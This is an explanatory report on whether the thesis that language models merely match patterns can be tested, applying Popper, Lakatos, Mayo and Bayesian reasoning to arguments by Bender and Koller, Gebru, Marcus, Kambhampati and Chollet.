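# Can the claim that language models only match patterns be tested?

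## What makes a claim about language models testable

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Companies further train the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to follow instructions and solve problems. Since 2020, some linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have argued that these models succeed only by recombining patterns from their training text, without reasoning or understanding. Their best-known phrase for the models is "stochastic parrots". This report calls these claims the pattern-matching thesis. Opponents hold that the models do reason and, in some sense, understand.

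Versions of the claim that language models only match patterns differ a great deal in how easily they could be proved wrong. Anyone can test whether a language model can multiply two ten-digit numbers without a calculator, so a critic who says that none can do it could easily be refuted. It is much less clear how to test the further claim that a model which gets the right answers still isn't *really* multiplying. Telling such claims apart takes a little philosophy of science and some knowledge of how the models work.

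### Predictions that could fail

In *Science*, a lecture on the origins of his philosophy, Karl Popper (1957) recalled telling the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained anything. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it has feelings of inferiority and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child has the same feelings and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper saw the theory's weakness in this constant success, which Adler's admirers considered its great strength.

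A theory is falsifiable, in Karl Popper's sense, if some conceivable observation would contradict it. A prediction is risky if rival theories imply that it is false and its failure would count against the theory that makes it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, for example, predicted that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge should appear slightly displaced in photographs taken during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions had found no displacement, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. The size of the displacement also mattered because, as Popper conceded in a footnote, classical physics can yield about half the effect.

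Some predictions are riskier than others. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's comparison of two weather forecasts. One forecaster predicts rain on exactly three days of next month, and another also names the days. A thirty-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast is correct in 4,060 of them and the second in one.

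An unfalsifiable claim may still be true or valuable. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some important things, but that their case files could not serve as evidence for their theories.

### Who gets the blame

Refuting a hypothesis is less straightforward than Popper's account suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with many auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem commented that physicists could have kept the particles and changed some other part of Newton's optics. Philosophers call this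 difficulty in refuting a hypothesis the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an assumption used to make it rather than the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

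Both sides of the argument over language models can find an explanation, possibly a true one, for results that count against them. If a model fails a logic puzzle, its defenders can blame an ambiguous question or too little room for the answer. If it passes, a sceptic can attribute this to contamination, meaning that the questions, the answers or close variants were in the training data.

Adjusting a theory after a failed prediction can be reasonable, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, offered a way to judge such adjustments. He assessed whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core that its adherents refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is theoretically progressive if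 each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessors nor its rivals would lead anyone to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that fails on either count is degenerating. Newton's programme let Edmond Halley predict a comet's return decades ahead, and the comet returned as predicted. Marxists, in Lakatos's telling, explained rising working-class living standards with a theory of imperialism that they devised after the fact.

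When a language model passes an exam, a sceptic may blame contamination, meaning that the questions were in its training data. In Lakatos's terms, this defence is progressive, as the prediction of Neptune was, if the sceptic also predicts that the score will collapse on questions written after training ended, and a test confirms this. If the score holds and the sceptic keeps blaming contamination for each new pass, the research programme is degenerating. The same applies to someone who believes models do more than match patterns and blames the wording of the prompt for every failure. However, Lakatos set no deadline. He allowed that programmes can take decades to get going and that a degenerating one can recover, so his criterion describes a trend, and a single result can't show that a programme is degenerating.

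### Tests that would have caught the error

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) focuses on the test instead of the theory. She argues that agreement between data and a claim is not evidence for the claim if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". One of her cases is a model from Duke University that purported to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. Its developers checked it against held-out data, but they had dropped more than half of the samples and kept only those that fitted best. When outside researchers applied the method and kept the data for building the model separate from the data for checking it, the predictions were no better than chance.

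In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for a severe test. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must have had a high probability of doing worse on the test if it were false. One result can severely test a modest claim but hardly test a bolder one. Van Dongen and colleagues work through Mayo's example of engineers who take 100 measurements of the water that a plant discharges and find an average of 152 degrees. If the true mean were 150 or lower, the average would have been below 152 more than 97% of the time, so "hotter than 150" passes severely. If the true mean were 153, the average would have been above 152 84% of the time, so "hotter than 153" has a severity of only 16%. Similarly, a good exam score can severely test the claim that a model does more than copy but hardly test the claim that it reasons as people do.

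### The same idea in numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating confidence in hypotheses given new evidence. It multiplies the prior confidence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

Suppose a sceptic is 70% confident in some version of the pattern-matching thesis and 30% confident in a rival. A certain result, perhaps a high score on brand-new puzzles, has a 5% chance of occurring if the thesis is true and a 60% chance if the rival is true. If the result occurs, multiplying each confidence by the matching chance gives 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the thesis and 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for the rival. Since 0.035 is about 16% of the sum, the sceptic's confidence in the thesis should fall from 70% to about 16%.

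Now make the thesis vaguer, so that it allows the result a 50% chance. The product for the thesis becomes 0.35, and the sceptic ends at 66%. Vagueness has protected the thesis almost completely. It also costs something, which shows when the result fails to occur:

| Chance the thesis gave the result | Confidence if it occurs | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 85% |
| 50% | 66% | 74% |

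The starting figure of 70% is a free choice. Bayesians disagree about what, beyond consistency, should constrain it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. A sceptic who started at 99% would still be at 89% after the result that took the other sceptic from 70% to 16%. But both can agree that the result was twelve times more probable under the rival than under the thesis, and a good test is designed to make that ratio large.

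The same calculation can account for Duhem's problem. The 5% figure applies only if the puzzles had not leaked. Suppose there was a 20% chance that they had, and that a leak would make a high score 90% likely under either hypothesis. The probability of a high score is then 22% under the thesis and 66% under the rival, and the sceptic's confidence in the thesis drops only to 44%. Ruling out a leak would therefore make a high score much stronger evidence against the thesis.

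Mayo objects to reading evidence off such ratios for two reasons. First, the hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it, yet it hardly supports the figure of 90%. In the example above, the rival's rise to 84% depends on the assumption that there is nothing in between, such as models that reason well about some subjects and badly about others. Second, the ratio is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis beforehand or built it afterwards to fit the data. A hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did gives the data a probability of one. Van Dongen and colleagues answer that severity belongs to the planning stage, where a specific prediction raises the amount of evidence an experiment can be expected to yield. That is good advice for designing a test, but it doesn't remove the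 worry about hypotheses built afterwards, for which it matters a lot who predicted what, and when.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots generate answers by repeating this process.

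Older language models estimated the probability of the next word by counting word sequences. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott explains in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that a trigram model bases its guess on the previous two words. If "salt and" occurs a thousand times in a collection of text and "pepper" follows 900 times, "pepper" gets 90%. This is pattern matching in the plainest sense, and it quickly fails because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, nearly all of which never occur in the collection and so have a raw count of zero. The table of counts also contains nothing that connects "dog" with "puppy".

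Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position, in proportions that depend on the content. In "the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the list for "they" can take in a large share of information from "councilmen". A small network then transforms the result. Training starts with the model's billions of internal settings at random values. A program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the settings to make that token slightly more probable. Similar words end up with similar lists, so the model can give sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written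 before.

A transformer is therefore not a table of word sequences, although it can memorise passages, but this does not mean that it reasons. Training rewards good predictions regardless of how the network arrives at them. A network trained to predict the next move in written chess games could reduce its error by learning which moves commonly follow which, or by keeping track of the pieces.

Text prediction is now only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. For a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The written steps matter because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can build on the results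 of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning complicates the sceptic's case because training now rewards correct answers as well as resemblance to human text. A sceptic can reply that it only selects among patterns the model had already learned from text, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent with a calculator will multiply correctly even if the network can't do so on its own, so a claim about what "the model" can do has to specify whether that includes the tools.

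### Three kinds of claim

Trott divides people who argue about whether language models understand into two camps. One camp takes a position he calls axiomatic rejection, which holds that the models do not understand, however they behave, because they lack something that understanding requires. The other applies a duck test, by which a model that behaves as though it understands probably does. If models cannot understand by definition, then any comprehension test that a model passes does not measure understanding, and psychologists may have to discard many of the tests they use on people. Duck testers have to decide how many tests are enough and what counts as passing. Trott leans towards the duck test but wants theories of understanding to guide the choice of tests, including theories about what must go on inside the system. This suggests sorting claims into three kinds.

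A **definitional claim** follows from what a word is taken to mean. An example is "understanding requires sensory contact with the world, so a system that has only ever received text does not understand". No exam score counts against this claim, but a critic can show that the definition excludes cases nearly everyone wants to include, or that its defenders apply it to machines but not to other cases. The claim may also have a factual part, such as the system having received only text, which would no longer be true if it received input from a camera. Quine denied that any statement is wholly immune to experience, and people do abandon definitions that have stopped being useful, but that is a decision about how to use a word, and no single experiment forces it.

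A **mechanistic claim** is about what happens inside a model, for example "a model that predicts chess moves keeps no record of where the pieces are". Researchers can look for such a record with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activity. If a probe recovers the positions, that is weak evidence against the claim, because the model might not use the information, or the probe might be working out the positions itself. The evidence is much stronger if researchers alter the apparent record and the predicted moves change to fit the altered board.

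A **behavioural claim** is about what a model can or cannot do, such as "Language models cannot solve kinds of puzzle that are missing from their training text." Success on such puzzles counts against this claim, provided that the puzzles really are new and someone set the pass mark beforehand. There is always a risk that a model succeeds by using a shortcut. Trott describes a test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which the language model BERT did well by exploiting telltale words. Once researchers removed those words, BERT scored at chance.

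Everyday slogans often mix all three kinds of claim. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of a language model's output. It can also be a mechanistic claim that nothing inside the model represents what the text is about, a behavioural claim that the model will fail at any task that needs planning, or a definitional claim that no output of a next-word predictor should be called reasoning. A critic who loses the behavioural argument can switch to the definitional one while repeating the same slogan, and may not notice the change.

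## The view that text alone cannot give a model meaning

The best-known argument that language models do not understand is based mainly on what they learn from, rather than on their test scores. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system which learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, the argument grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018. *Climbing towards NLU* won a prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

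### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller reason in five steps.

1. Form is anything people can observe about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning links form to something that is not language.
2. People speak because they want to get something across, which Bender and Koller call a communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, the meaning relation M is a subset of E × I. It contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i.
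3. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Listeners start from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever it occurs, and add what they know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to think of a hand tucked inside a coat.
4. Intents concern things outside language. These can be physical, like a window, or abstract, like a bank account.
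5. A language model, as Bender and Koller define it, learns only by predicting strings of text. It receives expressions and never intents, so it can't learn the relation between them, however much it reads.

Elementary probability supports part of this. Suppose a speaker has intent i with probability P(i) and then picks expression e with probability P(e | i). A model that only reads text sees expressions arrive with probability

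P(e) = Σᵢ P(i) P(e | i)

Swapping every intent about coconuts with an intent about mangoes, in both factors, leaves the sum unchanged, so no amount of text can show which arrangement is true. But the relations among the words don't change either, so a model could still learn from text that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and hold liquid, even if it couldn't pick one out of a fruit bowl. The calculation therefore supports a narrow conclusion about linking words to objects. It doesn't imply that a model must give bad advice about coconuts, although Bender and Koller thought a model would.

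### The octopus

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time O learns to predict how B will answer A and notices that some words turn up in similar contexts, though it has never seen any of the things the words stand for.

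One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as though he were B. Bender and Koller grant that O could manage small talk by producing new sentences like the ones B used to send, because small talk mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks how it went and what could be better. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about nails and mangoes, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply that O did not intend.

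Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argue that answering her requires accurately matching words to real things, as well as reasoning and creativity, and that O has no idea what A means. O would fail the Turing test at this point, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, but the bear eats A before she notices the failure.

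Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't matter that O has overheard only two castaways while a language model has been trained on survival manuals. O may listen for as long as he likes, they write, since the amount of text is irrelevant. People keep thinking of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a system without access to intents can only memorise. A system that has learned how thousands of words relate to one another could combine those relations to answer a new message.

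Bender and Koller also state their prediction in a form that is hard to refute. They say a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". If a system passes, one can always conclude that the test was not sensitive enough. But they also name some particular tests.

### Three plus five, and the bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on A's emergency, using a version with 774 million adjustable settings. They wrote the opening of a scene in which Robinson, chased by a bear, asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks, and they printed the first five continuations the model produced. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. In another, he suggests strapping the sticks to the chest. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to appear with "bear"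 and "stick", but had not learned what any of them meant.

Their Appendix B does the same with "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 variously continued it with seven, six, ten or five, and once with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM".

That was a risky prediction, because anyone who expected larger models to pick up arithmetic expected it to be false, and checking it takes a few seconds. It soon failed. In a later dispute on an internet forum, one participant pointed out that language models could already handle both of the paper's prompts in 2020, the year it came out. Those early models are the fair test because they had learned only by predicting text. Today's chatbots complete the sum easily, but they have had other kinds of training and so are not "pure" in the sense Bender and Koller meant.

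The failure of this prediction shows that a pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" with "eight", but it hardly tests whether the model grasps addition. The full sentence surely occurs many times in any large collection of text, so even a table of word sequences could complete it.

The bear prompt is a worse test because Bender and Koller never said what a good answer would be. The forum participant noted that the right advice depends on the species. With some bears you should use the sticks to look bigger and defend yourself, but with others that is the worst thing you can do, and you should play dead. He reported that models gave the right advice once the prompt specified the species.

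Another participant thought that the sum was the only claim anyone had refuted. He argued that an octopus that had overheard only trivial notes probably couldn't reason about catapults, and that it is not obvious a human child could either. The first participant answered that Bender and Koller never restricted O to trivial notes. Both have a point, because the octopus can stand for a system that has seen only the castaways' messages or for any model trained only on text. Nobody has trained a model on the telegrams of two castaways, and we would learn little about real models if someone did. But Bender and Koller insist that the amount of text makes no difference, so they must also hold that a text-only model that has read about bears would be equally useless to A, and that claim has held up poorly.

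### What else the 2020 argument ruled out

Bender and Koller describe two further experiments, which they consider deliberately unfair, to show what the training data lacks. In one, a model reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and must then execute a program. They admit that real code contains unit tests, which state the right output for a given input, and that a learner able to interpret these would have some access to meaning. Experiments on a model trained on ordinary public code therefore would not cleanly test whether text alone can give a model meaning.

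In the other experiment, a model gets English text and many photographs, with nothing linking them, and has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. The coconut-and-mango calculation shows why this might fail and how it might succeed. Dogs appear in photographs with leashes and parks, and the word "dog" appears in text with "leash" and "park". If the two patterns are similar enough, a system could match them up without captions. The forum participants disagreed about whether the model would succeed. One expected it to fail, while the other said that the internal representations of text-only models match those of image systems far better than chance, which would cast doubt on the claim. Commercial models that answer questions about pictures can't settle the disagreement, because they learn from pictures with captions.

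Translation is the most revealing case. Researchers had begun building systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller conceded that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, but added that this might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could therefore have taken poor translations as confirmation of their argument and responded to good ones by changing what counts as a test of understanding. Popper criticized Adler for this kind of flexibility, although Bender and Koller deserve credit for showing it openly and in advance.

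### "Stochastic parrots"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Most of the paper is about the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in text from the internet, and datasets too big for anyone to document. On meaning, they rely on the 2020 argument. They deny that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking, because nobody was sharing thoughts with the machine during training and it could not share any itself. They argue that readers supply the coherence themselves, out of the habit of looking for a mind behind words. They describe a language model as "haphazardly" stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine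 and without reference to meaning.

Some of these statements are easier to test than others. Bender and colleagues write that language models succeed only in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. This can't be tested unless someone lists those tasks beforehand, because any task a model succeeds at could be added to the list. They also say that removing the telltale cues from a test exposes the lack of understanding, as it did with the language model BERT. That is a testable prediction about behaviour. Whether the stitching claim is true depends on the length of the pieces. It is trivially true of all writing if the pieces are single words, and false if they are whole sentences, because models write sentences that nobody has written before.

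The paper's phrase "any model of the world" looks like a mechanistic claim, and researchers have tested it as one, for instance with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of a board game. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer sympathetic to the paper, reads the sentence as a claim about what the generated text rests on. He accepts that a language model may contain a model of its own closed world, built from the way people write. He thinks even a live railway timetable would change little, because the model would receive the train's state as more text. A probe that found a board position inside a network would refute the mechanistic reading but not Salvaggio's.

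### Seven readings of one phrase

In 2026, the researcher David Manheim distinguished seven claims that people make when they call language models stochastic parrots. The names of the claims are his, and the last column groups them by how one could test them.

| Reading | What it asserts | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Output follows statistics of which tokens came after which in the training text | Mechanistic |
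| Unreasoning | The model lacks the inner operations that make up reasoning, such as reflection | Mechanistic if it names the operations, otherwise definitional |
| Optimisation artefact | Apparent skill is a surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar material | Behavioural |
| Frozen knowledge | The model cannot revise its beliefs, because training has ended | Behavioural, or definitional if learning from the prompt does not count |
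| Social-normative | Reasoning means answering to other people for what one says | Definitional |
| Teleological | Reasoning serves goals, and the model has none | Mechanistic, or definitional if no goal would count as genuine |
| Spiritual | Reasoning needs consciousness, a soul or something else no computation supplies | Definitional |

Manheim considers the Markovian reading untenable. Strictly speaking, any model that reads a fixed number of tokens is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. But the state here is the entire text in view. With 50,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states, so the model can't be looking up how often each one occurred. The 2021 authors probably didn't mean this, since they say that word-counting models capture only local patterns and that transformers take in far more.

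Manheim thinks the optimisation-artefact reading is weak, because models now do well on much unfamiliar material. He also says the frozen-knowledge reading fails, because models have been able to use new information in a prompt since GPT-3. No evidence could test the spiritual reading. One reader objected that the list leaves out grounding, the connection between words and things. This is a serious gap, because the octopus story is mainly about grounding.

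Two people can both say "stochastic parrot" and agree on nothing that an experiment could check.

### What the authors take the phrase to be

Bender has mostly described "stochastic parrots" as a metaphor. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discusses the metaphor and its effects on public debate. In WHYY's radio piece *Artificial voices sound like us* (December 2024), Bender called the phrase "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand. In a June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, summarised in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that the phrase was never a label for all AI and was not an insult, and that it describes language models, which she said produce fluent text without understanding it.

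For Bender, then, the phrase is a metaphor used as a description, and it rests on the older argument about form and meaning. She was still presenting that argument in September 2023, when her slides for *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) listed form and meaning as the reason language models don't "understand". On the podcast Technology and Security, she said that the models capture what language looks like rather than what people use it to do. Part of her more recent work is advice on wording. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing software by its function and avoiding metaphors about thinking. People may or may not find this advice helpful, but benchmark scores are not evidence for or against it.

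Bender sometimes goes further. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared asking a model with asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is a claim about behaviour, and it is false, because models pass exams that a Magic 8 Ball would fail. She may have meant that training does not select for truth, so true sentences are a by-product of plausible ones. That was a fair description of GPT-3, but it is much less fair to reasoning models, whose training rewards answers that a checker has marked as correct.

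Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whom Google pushed out over the 2021 paper, argues that language models are still stochastic parrots. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, she said that companies have added many fancy things to models since GPT-3 but have not changed the underlying mechanism. Her example was a reported case in which a military AI system mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and American forces prepared to board it. She also said that because of how the models are built, no one can rely on their output even when it happens to be true.

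Gebru's practical warning is sensible, since a system that is usually right can still be too unreliable for a warship. But she counts errors as evidence that models are parrots without counting correct answers as evidence that they understand. In the same interview, she dismissed former employees of AI companies who suspect that models have begun to understand. She asked for published papers, open data and code, and peer review, which at least indicates the kind of evidence she would consider.

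Anyone who says that "stochastic parrots" has been refuted should therefore specify which statement they mean. A model's ability to add three and five refutes a sentence in a 2020 appendix, while a model's ability to track a game board is evidence against one reading of a 2021 sentence. Neither result refutes the metaphor, because it was never a hypothesis. For the same reason, people who like the metaphor can't present it as a scientific finding that has survived five years of testing.

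### Pictures, ratings and running code

A common reply to the 2020 argument is that many models now learn from images as well as text. Bender and Koller had already accepted that a system given other data along with text could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intended. They mention photographs and records of conversations marked with signs of whether the listener understood. They even exempt models later trained on reading-comprehension questions, because the answers specify how pieces of text relate in meaning.

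These exemptions cover nearly every model that people use today. Companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which carry some information about what the person wanted. A coding agent runs its programs and receives the output, which the Java experiment left out. The 2020 argument is about systems that learn only by predicting text, so it doesn't apply to these models. Gebru may still be right that the additions change nothing important, but she needs a new argument.

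One could try to build that argument from Bender and Koller's qualification. A rating is evidence that an answer pleased someone, but it is weak evidence of what that person had in mind. A photograph of a coconut doesn't help a model understand the word "mortgage". These are good reasons to think that a model's grounding is patchy. It is harder to defend the view that pictures don't count at all because they reach the model as numbers. The eye sends the brain a pattern of nerve signals, so anyone who rejects the numbers has to explain why nerve signals are any better.

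### Words that refer through other people

Another reply, from the philosophy of language, would apply even to a model that has only read text. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names, in which people today can talk about Aristotle because a long chain of speakers passed the name down to them.

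A language model's words come from the same community. If Putnam and Kripke are right, "coconut" in a model's output may refer to coconuts even though the model has never encountered one. This would also answer the coconut-and-mango problem. The model can't identify from text alone which fruit the word stands for, but on this view it doesn't have to, because the word's history fixes its reference.

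Bender and Koller have two good answers. First, Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and a real parrot that squawks "coconut" has no such intention. Second, Bender and Koller define understanding as working out what a speaker wants to communicate, and a word can refer to coconuts even if no one works that out.

Both answers depend on intentions, and it is not clear what would show that a machine had one. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues distinguish real communicative intent from software that merely steers a model towards a style or topic. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that criterion, a court could give a chatbot communicative intent by holding the company liable for its statements, even if nobody changed the model.

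## The view that models cannot reason beyond their training data

Other sceptics focus on the errors models make rather than on meaning. They argue that a language model does well on problems that resemble its training text but fails on others, because it has learned what solutions look like instead of how to find them.

This view is much easier to test than Bender and Koller's argument. If understanding is a link between words and a speaker's intentions, a right answer is weak evidence of it, because a system might produce the answer without the link. But accuracy should fall as problems get further from the training data if models cannot reason beyond it, and anyone can check that by counting right answers. Researchers can also compare models with a system that follows a procedure, such as a ten-line program that adds numbers, which does equally well on sums nobody has ever written down.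 The best-known holders of the view differ, though, on why models should fail and on what they should fail at.

### Examples without the rule

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument since 1998. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he described training small neural networks on a very simple function that returns its input unchanged. The training data contained only even numbers, written in binary. The networks gave correct outputs for some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place, and what they had learned about the other places didn't carry over.

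Marcus concludes that networks approximate a function where they have examples but do not learn the abstract rule. He thinks a system needs symbols to learn rules, meaning explicit variables and operations that work for any number the variables stand for. He therefore favours neurosymbolic hybrids, in which a network recognises patterns and conventional software does the planning and reasoning.

Marcus's claim about today's models is looser than his 1998 claim, which specified the network, the function and the numbers. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that generalisations "tend to break down" outside the training distribution, and that even reasoning models fail to reason beyond it "reliably". In 2026 he still saw weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University robot experiment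 in which a hybrid system succeeded on 78% of attempts at a four-block puzzle it had not trained on, while two systems built on language models never completed it. The result fits his prediction, but the hybrid was purpose-built, as he acknowledges, so the experiment hardly tests whether hybrids reason better in general.

### Retrieval in place of planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what someone stored in it. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) writes that a language model instead rebuilds an answer word by word from probabilities, mixing and matching, which makes it inventive but bad at strict recall. Planning requires searching through sequences of actions and checking that each action is possible after the one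 before. Kambhampati saw nothing in how language models are trained that would teach them to do this.

Kambhampati's group used Blocks World, a standard AI exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, to test whether language models reason or retrieve by resemblance. The group kept the problems the same but disguised the names of the objects and actions. Conventional planning programs still solve the disguised problems easily because they don't use the names' usual meanings. A system that retrieves by resemblance should do far worse, and GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 had done as well on the disguised problems as on the originals, that would have counted against the retrieval theory.

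Kambhampati also ruled out one kind of evidence against the theory. He wrote that if a model did well after extra training on planning problems, the training would only have converted planning into retrieval, and the result would not prove that the model could plan. He compared this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about candidates' reasoning the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly reveals who has prepared. The objection is a good one when a model has practised the same puzzle thousands of times, but if it applied to all training, no trained system could ever show that it could plan.

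Reasoning models later did better on the disguised problems. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) attributed this to reinforcement learning that rewards attempts with right answers, a process they called compiling reasoning into retrieval. If they are right, a model trained on problems of one size will soon fail as problems get larger, for example when it multiplies numbers with more digits. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

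By July 2026 Kambhampati placed approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He said of language models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". In his account, each model has an "inference horizon", a limit to the chains of steps it can follow, and newer models have more distant horizons. Researchers can look for a particular model's horizon if they know the problem sizes it trained on. But if the next model's horizon can lie at any distance, no score by that model will contradict the theory.

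Kambhampati also denies that the steps a model writes are a record of its reasoning. His lab found that swapping a model's correct steps for wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. That is good evidence that performance doesn't always depend on what the steps say. It doesn't rule out reasoning inside the network, which could be computing something the steps don't describe.

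### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not by itself show intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can get a system to any level of skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability, but the same inference doesn't work for a chess program. For Chollet, a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

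No chess result could refute this, since it follows from the definition. But Chollet also built a test that was meant to be impossible to pass by memorisation. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. In January 2025, Chollet wrote that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, rather than "pure memorized skill" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog).

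Chollet's complaint is also narrower than people often make it. The abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* says that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of learning from text, "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reports that he regards systems that adapt while they work on a problem as a different development that brought major progress. A success by such a system is therefore not evidence against his claim about pretraining.

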